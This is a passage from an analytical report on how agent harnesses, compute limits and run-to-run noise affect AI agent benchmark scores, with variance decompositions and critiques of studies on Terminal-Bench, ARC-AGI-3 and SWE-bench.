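The bottom of the range has a problem too, because faulty tasks caused a good part of Claude Code's low score with Opus 4.6. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench released version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Some had depended on outside software that had since changed, some gave agents too little memory or time, and some had tests that didn't match the instructions. Among the agents compared on both versions, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, at 12.1%. Its new score would be about 70% if that figure means percentage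 points, or 65% if it means a relative increase.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 also allows a cleaner comparison, because the benchmark's own team ran the agents. It lists six models in both a native harness and Terminus 2.

| Model | Native harness | Terminus 2 | Native harness minus Terminus 2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% (Codex) | 78.2% | +5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% (Claude Code) | 80.4% | +2.7 |
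| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% (Claude Code) | 74.6% | +4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% (Gemini CLI) | 70.3% | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% (Claude Code) | 66.1% | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% (Gemini CLI) | 74.4% | −8.1 |

The median absolute gap is about 4 points. Each score has a published margin of 2 to 3 points. If those margins are standard errors, only the Gemini 3 Pro gap is more than twice the standard error of the difference. Claude Code, the weakest of the ten harnesses in March, beat Terminus 2 with all three Claude models in this comparison.

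### ARC-AGI-3 and the provider's own memory features

ARC-AGI-3 tests agents on unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The score depends on whether an agent solves the game and how many actions it needs compared with people.

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every developer's models the same minimal interface. Between actions, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing context. For GPT-6 Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and summarises the history when it grows too long.

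The well-known pair of scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, takes the best result in each harness, and those results used different reasoning-effort settings. ARC Prize also gives the scores at matching settings:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
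| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Comparing only the best score in each harness understates this gap at most settings. A larger budget can't explain the gap, because the Standard runs cost more at every setting ($26,000 to $50,000, compared with $17,000 to $23,000). These are single runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is too consistent to be chance.

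OpenAI had already tried a similar swap on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI preserved its reasoning and summarised older history. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so the official harness removed information the model had learned to use. The headline comparison changed both settings together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

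The Decoder reports that ARC Prize withholds these features because standardised settings make comparisons between developers fair. OpenAI uses them because its products do. Both reasons are sensible, but the resulting scores measure different things, and mixing them is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, set Astra's 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard one. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still about 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol.

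Scores differ even more in other ARC-AGI-3 comparisons. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares its own score using Claude Opus 5 with the model's official 30.16%. Its harness let the model write and run programs, which the official one does not. Strands also tested 25 games, the number in the public set, while official scores come from a set that ARC Prize keeps off the internet. Tuning a harness to known games can have a large effect. In a test with Duke University described by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one with a hand-made harness.

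### Same model, same harness, different computer

Scores can also change when both the model and the harness stay the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0 that varied only the computing resources available to the agent.

Anthropic had noticed that its Terminal-Bench scores didn't match those on the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system treated these amounts as strict limits and ended any run that exceeded them, even briefly, while the leaderboard's system allowed short overruns.

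Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six resource settings, from the strict limit to no limit at all. The effect came in two parts:

| Resources | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limit | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, within noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

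Increasing resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes, and most of the runs that no longer crashed still failed. Beyond that point, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the agent was also solving tasks in ways that the tighter limits had ruled out. In one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of data-analysis packages, and with little memory the installation crashes before they write any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. The resource limit can therefore help one model more than another.

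The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need fewer resources. Five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leads under 3 points unless evaluators have documented and matched their settings.

Six points is more than the gap between the native harness and Terminus 2 for five of the six models on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Unless two teams ran their agents on similar machines, a gap of that size between harnesses could come entirely from the hardware. Anthropic has also seen pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when demand is high, but it has not measured this effect.

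### Sixty-four pairs and the typical gap

*The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, 2026) collects 64 pairs of leaderboard entries that share a model and a benchmark but use different harnesses. The median gap in score was 15.6 points and the largest was 48, and 70% of pairs differed by at least 10 points. Most pairs come from HAL, and the rest from SWE-bench's public records and ARC Prize.

These figures describe the published pairs accurately enough, but they overstate what a developer should expect from switching between two good harnesses.

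One reason is that Donahue compared the highest-scoring system with the lowest for each model in the SWE-bench records. That gap tends to grow with the number of entries, even if the harnesses don't become any more different. For example, the best and worst of the ten Terminal-Bench entries for Claude Opus 4.6 are 23.8 points apart, but the average gap between two entries chosen at random is 8.2.

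Noise also inflates the median, because Donahue counts every gap as positive. If two harnesses are equally good and an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 50 tasks, a single run on each will differ by about 8 points on average. Fourteen of the 64 pairs come from HAL's 50-task coding benchmark, and their median gap is 31 points, so noise accounts for only part of it.

More important, 36 of the pairs compare a harness built for the benchmark with a general-purpose one, and the specialised harness scored higher in 34 of them. This is good evidence that a coding agent needs suitable tools, but few developers would consider a coding harness that lacks them. On benchmarks where the harnesses were more alike, the medians were lower, at 10 points on SWE-bench Verified and 8 on Online Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks.

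Published comparisons may also leave out results that don't fit. Donahue reports that Claude Code beat the CORE-Agent harness by 18 to 36 points on CORE-Bench Hard with each of three Claude models. HAL also lists a fourth, Claude Opus 4.1, which scored lower with Claude Code (42.2%) than with CORE-Agent (51.1%). Companies have more reason to publish a harness change that raised their score by 20 points than one that made no difference.

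Donahue also finds that gaps are larger for newer models, by 2.6 points a year, and concludes that models are not outgrowing their harnesses. But he notes that newer models have more leaderboard entries. Where a pair is the best and worst entries, having more entries would widen the gap even if harnesses mattered no more than before.

Two sets of comparisons have the fewest of these problems. The median gap was about 4 points for the six models that the Terminal-Bench team ran in two harnesses, and about 3 points for the six models run on SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent and similar harnesses. The typical gap between two capable coding harnesses with a strong recent model is therefore probably closer to 4 points than to 16. Much larger gaps are real, but they tend to occur when a harness lacks the right tools for the task or discards information the model needs.

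### Reading a leaderboard as a ranking of models

A leaderboard that mixes harnesses ranks agents rather than models, so a model's place can depend on how many teams have built an agent around it. Epoch AI's version of the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard lists only the best agent for each model. In March, that rule would have given Opus 4.6 a score of 81.8%, about 10 points above its median entry. An equally good model with a single average submission would have scored about 10 points lower.

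Running every model in the same harness removes this advantage. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, uses Terminus 2 for all models. However, one harness may suit some models better than others. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Gemini 3 Pro ranks last of the six models when each runs in its native harness, but fourth when they all run in Terminus 2. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 also swap the top two places, though the differences between them are small enough to be due to chance.

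A small lead is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another, even when both run in the same harness. Zhang and colleagues report that six leading models were within 4.9 points of each other on SWE-Bench Pro in Scale's harness. A typical change of harness, or a higher memory limit, could reorder many of them.

The harness is usually less likely to explain a large lead than a small one, but how large the lead needs to be depends on how much harnesses change scores on that benchmark. In ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort leads Claude Opus 5 by about 33 points. A lead that large would be hard to attribute to the harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but on ARC-AGI-3, preserving Astra's reasoning and summarising its history added 36 points at the same effort setting. We therefore can't tell from the Standard scores alone how the two models would compare with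 their developers' own memory features.

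## How score variance is split between model, harness and interaction

Researchers can separate the effects of models and harnesses by running every model in every harness on the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues did this with three models and three harnesses in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. Scores varied far more between harnesses than between models, which they use to support a broader claim that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks.

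### The experiment

Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks to roughly match the full benchmark's mix of difficulty. They ran each model in each harness twice on every task, with a limit of 50 steps per run. They chose three models with almost equal scores on a public coding leaderboard: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (44.6), Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 (45.4) and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 (45.3).

The harnesses are successive upgrades of one design. H1 keeps the whole history, describes every tool at length and never retries a failed tool call. H2 summarises older steps and retrieves the most relevant ones, offers fewer tools and retries some failed calls. H3 adds a check after each step, detects repeated actions and can return to an earlier state when something goes wrong.

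These are the success rates in percent, averaged over the two runs:

| Model | H1 (minimal) | H2 (improved) | H3 (full) | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.00 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.17 |
| Harness's average | 53.17 | 58.00 | 63.17 | 58.11 |

### Effects and sums of squares

The decomposition writes each score as a sum of four terms:

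y_mh = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh

Here μ is the overall average, 58.11. The model effect α_m is the model's average minus μ, and the harness effect β_h is the harness's average minus μ. The interaction γ_mh is the remainder. For GLM-5.1 in H3, the first three terms give 58.11 + 0.06 + 5.06 = 63.22. The actual score was 65.5, so the interaction is +2.28, meaning H3 suited GLM-5.1 better than it suited the other two models.

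The model effects are +0.06 for GLM-5.1, +0.89 for GPT-5.4 and −0.94 for Kimi K2.6. The harness effects are −4.94, −0.11 and +5.06. The interactions are:

| Model | H1 | H2 | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | −0.72 | −1.56 | +2.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.94 | −0.39 | −0.56 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −0.22 | +1.94 | −1.72 |

To compare the three parts, square each effect and add up the squares over all nine cells. Each model effect counts three times, once per harness, and each harness effect counts three times, once per model:

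SS_M = 3 Σ α_m²,  SS_H = 3 Σ β_h²,  SS_MH = Σ γ_mh²

| Part | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 5.06 | 3% |
| Harness | 150.06 | 88% |
| Interaction | 16.28 | 9% |
| Total | 171.39 | 100% |

The model, harness and interaction parts add up exactly to the total squared deviation of the nine scores from their mean of 58.11. They do so because every model ran equally often in every harness, which makes the effects sum to zero and the cross terms cancel. Public leaderboards are missing many model-harness combinations, so the split is no longer unique.

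The harness averages span 10 points and the model averages span 1.8, a ratio of about 5.5. Squaring turns that into a ratio of about 30 between the sums of squares. The harness's 88% share therefore doesn't mean that it produces 88% of an agent's score, or that it matters 30 times as much as the model.

### Two meanings of model variance

Zhang and colleagues report a different figure, a ratio of 7.8 between harness variance (HV) and model variance (MV). They use each symbol in two senses, which give different results.

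Their decomposition formula defines MV as the variance of the model averages (58.17, 59.00 and 57.17), which is 0.56. Their definitions and results instead use the variance between models within each harness, averaged over the harnesses, which is 2.37. For HV, the first method gives 16.7 and the second gives 18.5.

The two senses can give very different results. In an invented example, model A scores 40% in one harness and 60% in another, while model B scores 60% and 40%. Both models average 50%, so the variance of the model averages is zero. But within each harness the models are 20 points apart, so the average variance within a harness is 100, all of it due to the interaction between model and harness.

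Wang and colleagues prove the general relationship in *MedicalHarness*. With the model fixed, a score differs from that model's average by β_h + γ_mh. Squaring and averaging this over the grid gives the average HV, and the same steps with the harness fixed give the average MV:

average HV = (SS_H + SS_MH) / N,  average MV = (SS_M + SS_MH) / N

N is the number of scores in the grid, here nine. Both averages include the interaction. In this grid, it makes up about three quarters of the average MV, so most of the model variance in the 7.8 ratio comes from the models responding differently to the harnesses. Without the interaction, the ratio would be 29.7.

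Because both averages include the same interaction, the average HV exceeds the average MV only when SS_H exceeds SS_M. A large interaction pulls the ratio of the two averages towards 1 but can't change which average is larger.

### Whether the reversals exceed chance

The models' ranking also changed between harnesses. GPT-5.4 was best in H1, Kimi K2.6 in H2 and GLM-5.1 in H3. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of models across pairs of harnesses, and the order of the two models reversed in six of nine comparisons.

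Six reversals out of nine is the most that this grid could contain. Any two models can come in only two orders, so at least two of the three harnesses must rank them the same way. If the three models were equally good and luck alone set their order in each harness, six reversals would appear about 47% of the time.

The grid's repeat runs suggest very little noise, since no score changed by more than one point between the first run and the second. That implies a standard error of about 0.6 points for the gap between two models in one harness. If so, three of the six reversals are very unlikely to be due to run-to-run chance. The other three depend on a gap of half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts. The first run alone contains only three reversals, because two of the gaps are ties.

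Other studies found much more noise. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models in two harnesses at two randomness settings, running each combination ten times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. With 100 tasks instead of 500, the standard deviation would be √5 times as large, or 1.6 to 4.0 points.

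Even at the low end of that range, the chance that all nine pairs of runs would agree to within a point is only about 1 in 500. These three models may be unusually consistent. Totals can also stay similar while results on individual tasks change. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite with a standard deviation of only 0.49 points. Each run solved about 18% of the tasks, but 33% were solved in at least one run. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, 11.5% of tasks changed between pass and fail when the same model ran twice. If such changes were random, the totals of two runs on 100 tasks would typically differ by about 3.4 points.

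If noise is at the median level from Bjarnason and colleagues, the gap between two models in one harness would have a standard error of about 3.4 points, even after averaging two runs. The largest such gap in the grid is 5.0 points, so none of the rankings would be reliable. Noise of that size alone would produce, on average, a model sum of squares of about 11 and an interaction sum of squares of about 22, both more than the 5 and 16 in the grid.

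The harness effect is distinguishable from noise under either noise estimate. Moving from H1 to H3 raised all three models' scores, by 10 points on average, with a standard error of about 1.9 under the larger estimate.

These estimates concern repeat runs on the same 100 tasks. A different sample of tasks could also change the results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the standard error of the gap between two models, A and B, that attempt the same tasks:

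SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the models' task scores. It is usually positive, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models, and a positive r makes the comparison more precise. A 58% success rate from a single run on 100 tasks has a standard error of 4.9 points. If r is 0.5, the gap between two such models also has a standard error of 4.9 points. A second run reduces this somewhat, but repeat runs can't remove the part that comes from the choice of tasks.

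So the reversals may be real on these 100 tasks but not hold on others. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a 2-point difference between agents on the same 500 tasks takes about nine runs of each agent. For 100 tasks, their formula gives about 44 runs, whereas Zhang and colleagues' grid had two.

### Adding a weaker model

The 88% share for the harness also depends on which models are in the grid. Suppose a fourth model scores 33.2%, 38.0% and 43.2% in the three harnesses, 20 points below the average of the other three models each time. It gains as much from each upgrade as they do on average, but the harness's share of the variance would fall because adding this model increases the variance between models.

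| Grid | Model | Harness | Interaction | Ratio of average HV to average MV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published grid | 3% | 88% | 9% | 7.8 |
| With the weaker fourth model | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0.23 |
| Published grid without H1 | 4% | 71% | 25% | 3.3 |

Adding the fourth model raises the average model variance from 2.4 to 77 but barely changes the average harness variance, which falls from 18.5 to 18.0. A fourth model that scored only about 9 points below the others would make the model and harness shares equal.

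A variance share therefore depends on which models and harnesses are in the grid, and is not a constant for agents in general. Wang and colleagues' results also show this with real models. On their patient-history questions, the ratio fell from 1.45 with three models to 0.64 after they added two more.

For their grid, Zhang and colleagues picked models with nearly equal scores, which keeps the model variance small, and built harnesses ranging from minimal to full, which makes the harness variance large. Both choices favour a large harness share. This design is a sensible way to test whether a harness can affect scores, but it can't show how much harnesses usually affect them, because few developers choosing a harness today would consider one as bare as H1.

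H3 doesn't seem to be a very strong harness either. GPT-5.4 scored 63.5% in it, the same as the average score Bjarnason and colleagues got on the full benchmark with Devstral-2, an open-weight model, in their own minimal harness. GPT-5.4 is probably the stronger model, so something in the setup may have lowered its score, perhaps the 50-step limit or the 4,096-token cap on each reply.

The choice of scale matters too, especially when the models differ widely in ability. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, add the abilities of model and harness inside a logistic curve:

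P(success) = σ(θ_m + θ_s − β_j)

Here θ_m is the model's ability, θ_s the harness's (the s stands for "scaffold") and β_j the difficulty of task j. The formula has no interaction term, but a harness that adds 1 to the sum raises a weaker model's chance of success from 50% to 73% and a stronger model's from 90% to 96%. The difference between these gains, 23 and 6 percentage points, would appear as an interaction in the decomposition above. Part of an interaction in percentage points may therefore only reflect that scores can't exceed 100%. This makes little difference in the published grid, where all scores lie between 52% and 65.5%.

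### The wider thesis

Zhang and colleagues claim that, for long tasks and models of comparable ability, the harness often accounts for at least as much score variance as the model. They call this the Binding Constraint Thesis. They conclude that a leaderboard can rank models fairly only if it discloses the harness and either uses the same one for every model or varies it systematically.

Zhang and colleagues base the thesis partly on control theory, the study of systems that correct themselves using feedback. The harness controls what the model sees, including feedback about its own errors. They therefore argue that the harness determines whether a run keeps moving towards its goal, how quickly relevant information drops out of the context, and how many steps pass before information about a problem reaches the model.

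Their logs fit this account. Runs in H1 often reached a plausible fix, then used up their steps or broke tests that had passed. H3's checks caught failed edits and ineffective test commands before the agent submitted its work. However, the argument understates the model's role. A model can choose to run the tests or reread a file without being prompted by the harness, and in Wang and colleagues' experiments, removing the planning tool hurt one model on browser tasks but not the other. Zhang and colleagues propose ways to measure recovery and delay but didn't apply them to the grid.

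The rest of their evidence comes from published harness changes, which show that changing the harness can produce large gains. For example, GPT-5.4's Terminal-Bench 2 score rose from 69.7% to 77.0% after an automated system revised its harness. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points from a change of harness, about twice the spread among six leading models in one harness. The paper treats this ratio as a rough lower bound on harness variation relative to model variation, but the gain comes from a single model, and one of its two scores is in doubt. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that public harnesses differ in many ways at once, so these comparisons can't show which parts of a harness cause the variation.

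Adding a search tool called WarpGrep on SWE-Bench Pro reversed the ranking of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but this is a weaker example of interaction than it looks. The tool added between 2.1 and 2.2 points for every model, so its effect barely depended on the model. If both models received the tool, they must have been almost tied beforehand.

### What would refute it

Zhang and colleagues limit the thesis to long tasks and to comparisons where no model is far more capable than the rest. By "long" they mean that a task takes many steps of tool use, error recovery and context management, not that it would take a person a long time. In their sample, 91 of the 100 tasks would take a person less than an hour.

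They also say that an experiment would refute the thesis if it varied both models and harnesses on long tasks, used comparable models, and found that the average model variance was larger than the average harness variance. By Wang and colleagues' result, this means finding that SS_M is larger than SS_H.

This test doesn't match every version of the claim. Elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues say that the harness and interaction terms together outweigh the model term. If a grid had shares of 40% for the model, 30% for the harness and 30% for the interaction, that version would hold, by 60% to 40%, but the version tested here would fail because the average model variance would still exceed the average harness variance. Grouping the interaction with the harness is also a choice, since it belongs equally to the model and the harness.

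Restricting the thesis to comparable models makes it largely true by definition, because models with similar abilities will usually have a small model variance. If an experiment did find large differences between models, a defender could reply that the models weren't comparable. Zhang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by choosing models with similar scores on a separate leaderboard, which doesn't guarantee similar scores in the experiment. But they acknowledge that the leaderboard scores may also depend on the harness, and they leave open how to define comparable models and how to measure the difference between two harnesses.

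## What the controlled comparisons of models and harnesses found

In Zhang and colleagues' 3 by 3 grid, the range of harness averages was about 5.5 times as wide as the range of model averages. In a much larger comparison, the range of model effects was 5.2 times as wide as the range of harness effects. Both ratios can be accurate, because the two studies compared very different sets of models and harnesses. Results from other controlled comparisons also vary, mostly because researchers chose different models, harnesses, tasks and budgets.

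### A wide range of models

Harbor is a software library that converts benchmarks to a common format so that different agents can attempt them. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) used it in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* to run eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. The models ranged from the small GPT-5 nano to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model ran in Terminus 2 and in its developer's native harness (Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI). They ran every combination three times, which cost more than $300,000 in compute.

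Some benchmarks are much harder than others, so Shi and colleagues used a linear mixed model to separate difficulty from the effects of model and harness. In its simplest form, such a model is

y_bmh = μ + u_b + α_m + β_h + ε_bmh

Here y_bmh is the score on benchmark b of model m in harness h, and μ is the overall average. The term u_b raises or lowers every agent's score on that benchmark by the same amount. It is a random intercept, meaning the fit treats its 54 values as draws from one distribution with variance τ². The model effect α_m and the harness effect β_h are fixed numbers, and ε_bmh is what remains, with variance σ². The intraclass correlation, τ²/(τ² + σ²), was 0.75, so benchmark difficulty accounts for 75% of the combined variance of u_b and ε_bmh.

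The highest and lowest model effects differed by 0.451, while the harness effects differed by at most 0.087. If scores run from 0 to 1, those are differences of about 45 and 9 percentage points. Six of the eight model coefficients were statistically significant, compared with two of the four harness coefficients.

The ratio of 5.2 is somewhat inflated because the study had twice as many models as harnesses, and larger groups tend to have wider ranges. If model and harness effects came from the same normal distribution, the range of eight effects would be about 1.4 times the range of four, and adjusting for this lowers the ratio to about 3.8. The ratio also depends heavily on the weakest models, since comparing only the leading models would probably give a much smaller range of model effects.

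A more serious limit is that no model ran in another developer's native harness. Suppose any model scores 2 points higher in Codex than in Terminus 2, and GPT models gain another 6 because OpenAI trained them in Codex. The fit would estimate Codex's advantage at 8 points, although a Claude model would gain only 2. Only experiments that run Claude models in Codex and GPT models in Claude Code could separate the harness's general effect from the effect of training in it.

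The formula also averages each harness's effect over all the benchmarks, so a harness that adds 15 points on half of them and subtracts 15 on the other half would have an effect of zero.

Other evidence suggests that native harnesses don't have a large, consistent advantage. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared native harnesses with four others on three benchmarks. Claude Code gave Claude Opus 5 its best score on two of the benchmarks, but on Terminal-Bench 4 it was 7.9 points behind OpenHands. Codex never gave GPT-6 Astra its best score, but was always within 5 points of the best harness. Comparing a native harness with the best of four alternatives, picked after seeing the scores, favours the alternatives. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, ran four models in both Claude Code and Codex and found that neither harness was consistently better.

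### One factor behind 54 benchmarks

Shi and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis on the scores of 16 agents across 54 benchmarks. A single component explained most of the variation, and they interpret it as a shared capability factor. The differences between harnesses added one more component.

They then selected benchmarks one at a time to find out how many were needed to represent the rest. Once they had selected 12, every remaining benchmark had a rank correlation of at least 0.7, ignoring sign, with at least one of those 12. Within a typical benchmark, three well-chosen tasks ranked the agents in almost the same order as the full benchmark, with an average rank correlation of 0.92.

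This is encouraging for forecasting agent scores from a capability score. But the table contains only eight models, each counted twice, and their wide range of quality inflates the correlations. A rank correlation of 0.7 also leaves about half the variation in rank unexplained. Scores on some specialised benchmarks, such as FinanceAgent and the biology benchmark LabBench, were hard to predict from the others.

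### Leaving out one model or one harness

Two other studies published enough scores to show how much the result depends on a single model or harness.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in seven harnesses that people mostly use as everyday assistants, such as OpenClaw and Hermes. Each combination of model and harness ran three times on 350 GitHub issues. With Qwen 3.6-flash, the weakest model, scores ranged from 38.5% in GenericAgent to 62.8% in Hermes, a gap of 24.3 points. With each of the other two models, the same two harnesses differed by 10.2 points.

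*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran each of ten models once in each of seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks, scored with partial credit. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose.

These shares come from splitting the published scores into sums of squares, as with the 3 by 3 grid. They exclude one Claw-SWE-Bench harness, which an automated method had tuned on the test tasks.

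| Scores included | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claw-SWE-Bench, 3 models and 6 harnesses | 75% | 19% | 6% |
| The same without Qwen 3.6-flash | 63% | 35% | 2% |
| The same with all 3 models but without GenericAgent | 91% | 6% | 3% |
| Harness-Bench, 10 models and 7 harnesses | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| The same without Qwen3.8-27B | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| The same without Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B | 31% | 28% | 41% |

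In Claw-SWE-Bench, dropping the weakest model nearly doubles the harness's share, while dropping the weakest harness cuts it by two thirds. In Harness-Bench, one model's poor results in two harnesses, Goose and Nanobot, account for much of the interaction. The eight models in the last row have average scores within 5 points of each other, so the model's share is much smaller there.

The interaction estimate in that row is probably too high, because Yao and colleagues ran each model-harness pair only once, so the estimate includes run-to-run noise. Noise would produce about two thirds of the estimated interaction if scores varied between runs by 1.5 points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified.

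Yao and colleagues also tested whether a developer could make use of the interaction between model and harness. They chose the best harness for each model on some of the tasks and measured the results on the rest. Compared with using one harness for every model, this changed the average score by at most 0.14 points but raised the share of tasks with full credit by about 2.6 points.

The difference between harnesses can also depend heavily on the measure used. GLM-5.3's average scores in OpenCode and Codex were only 1.7 points apart, but its full-credit rate was 13.5 points higher in OpenCode. A business that needs finished work would care more about the full-credit rate.

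A low score can also come from the way an evaluator connects a harness to the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues first ran OpenClaw with a minimal connection that required the model to write its code changes as a patch in a strict text format. GLM 5.1 solved 19.3% of the tasks, and 69% of its patches couldn't be applied. The same model in the same harness solved 71.2% when it edited files directly and the evaluation software extracted the changes.

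### The same harnesses on different tasks

In *MedicalHarness*, Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models, with 26 to 120 billion parameters, in five product harnesses (OpenClaw, Hermes, ZeroClaw, Codex and Claude Code). Every model ran three times in every harness on all 107 tasks, for 8,025 runs. This design can separate the model-harness interaction from the harness effect, which Harbor's could not, and the repeated runs show how much scores vary by chance.

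| Task type | Model | Harness | Interaction | Run-to-run variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculations | 73.2% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| Patient histories | 47.4% | 25.4% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Data processing | 36.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 39.8% |
| Browser work | 73.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 8.0% |
| Average | 57.5% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 18.2% |

On average, the model accounts for about 58% of the variance, and the harness and its interaction with the model together account for about a quarter. The harness matters most for questions about patient histories, where GPT-OSS-120B scored 36% in ZeroClaw and 80% in Claude Code. Many of the differences on those questions came from whether the agent submitted an answer.

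The average gives all four task types equal weight, even though no pair of model and harness scored above 10% on data processing. The differences in that row are therefore only a few points.

Chance also inflates the interaction in this study. With three runs for each of the 25 pairs, the run-to-run variation has 50 degrees of freedom and the interaction has 16, so noise should add about 16/50 of the run-to-run share to the interaction. That is about 6 of the interaction's 12 percentage points on average, and nearly all of the interaction on data processing. Subtracting the expected noise from the harness and interaction terms lowers their combined share from 24% to about 17%.

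The best harness for a model can also depend on the task. In Harness-Bench, OpenCode was the best of the seven harnesses for Qwen3.8-27B, 3.4 points ahead of Claude Code. But Liu and Han found that the same model scored about 8 points lower in OpenCode than in Claude Code on SWE-bench Verified. The two studies may have used different harness versions and limits, so the tasks may not explain the whole reversal.

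Some tasks depend heavily on the tools a harness provides. GAIA is a set of general-assistant questions that can require searching the web, reading files or running code. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three harnesses and planned three attempts at each of 139 questions. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct, the basic agent loop, and 84% in a harness with separate planner, actor and rater roles.

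That 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a fault in how Anthropic's web tool reported errors. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The fault mostly affected the two planning harnesses, so 14 points is probably too low. But 28 could be too high if the excluded runs were on unusually hard questions.

ReAct also had a web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. The two planning harnesses had identical tools, and with Opus their fitted advantages over ReAct were almost the same. Much of the gap could therefore come from the tools rather than from how the harnesses organise planning.

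Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, is a cleaner example. On the easier questions, it scored 22.6% in the harness that writes a whole plan before acting, clearly below its score in the other planning harness. GPT-5.5's scores differed by at most 6 points between harnesses at either difficulty level.

On the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap of the three Claude models once the faulty runs were removed, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the harness. Starace turned reasoning off for every model, so the planning harnesses may have made up for planning that Opus would normally do in its reasoning. In Harness-Bench, however, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76.

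### Time limits and token counts

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports small differences in success rates but very large ones in token use. Vats and Golev ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses. Each model-harness pair attempted 50 command-line tasks once, with a 15-minute limit.

| Harness | Success rate, Qwen | Success rate, MiniMax | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
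|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

With the same model, the harnesses were 0 to 8 points apart, while the two models were 4 to 10 points apart in the same harness. With only 50 tasks, even the 8-point gap has a 95% interval from 0 to 18 points. The paper's breakdown of failures lists fewer solved tasks for some model-harness pairs than its reported scores imply, which would make the largest gap between harnesses 10 points.

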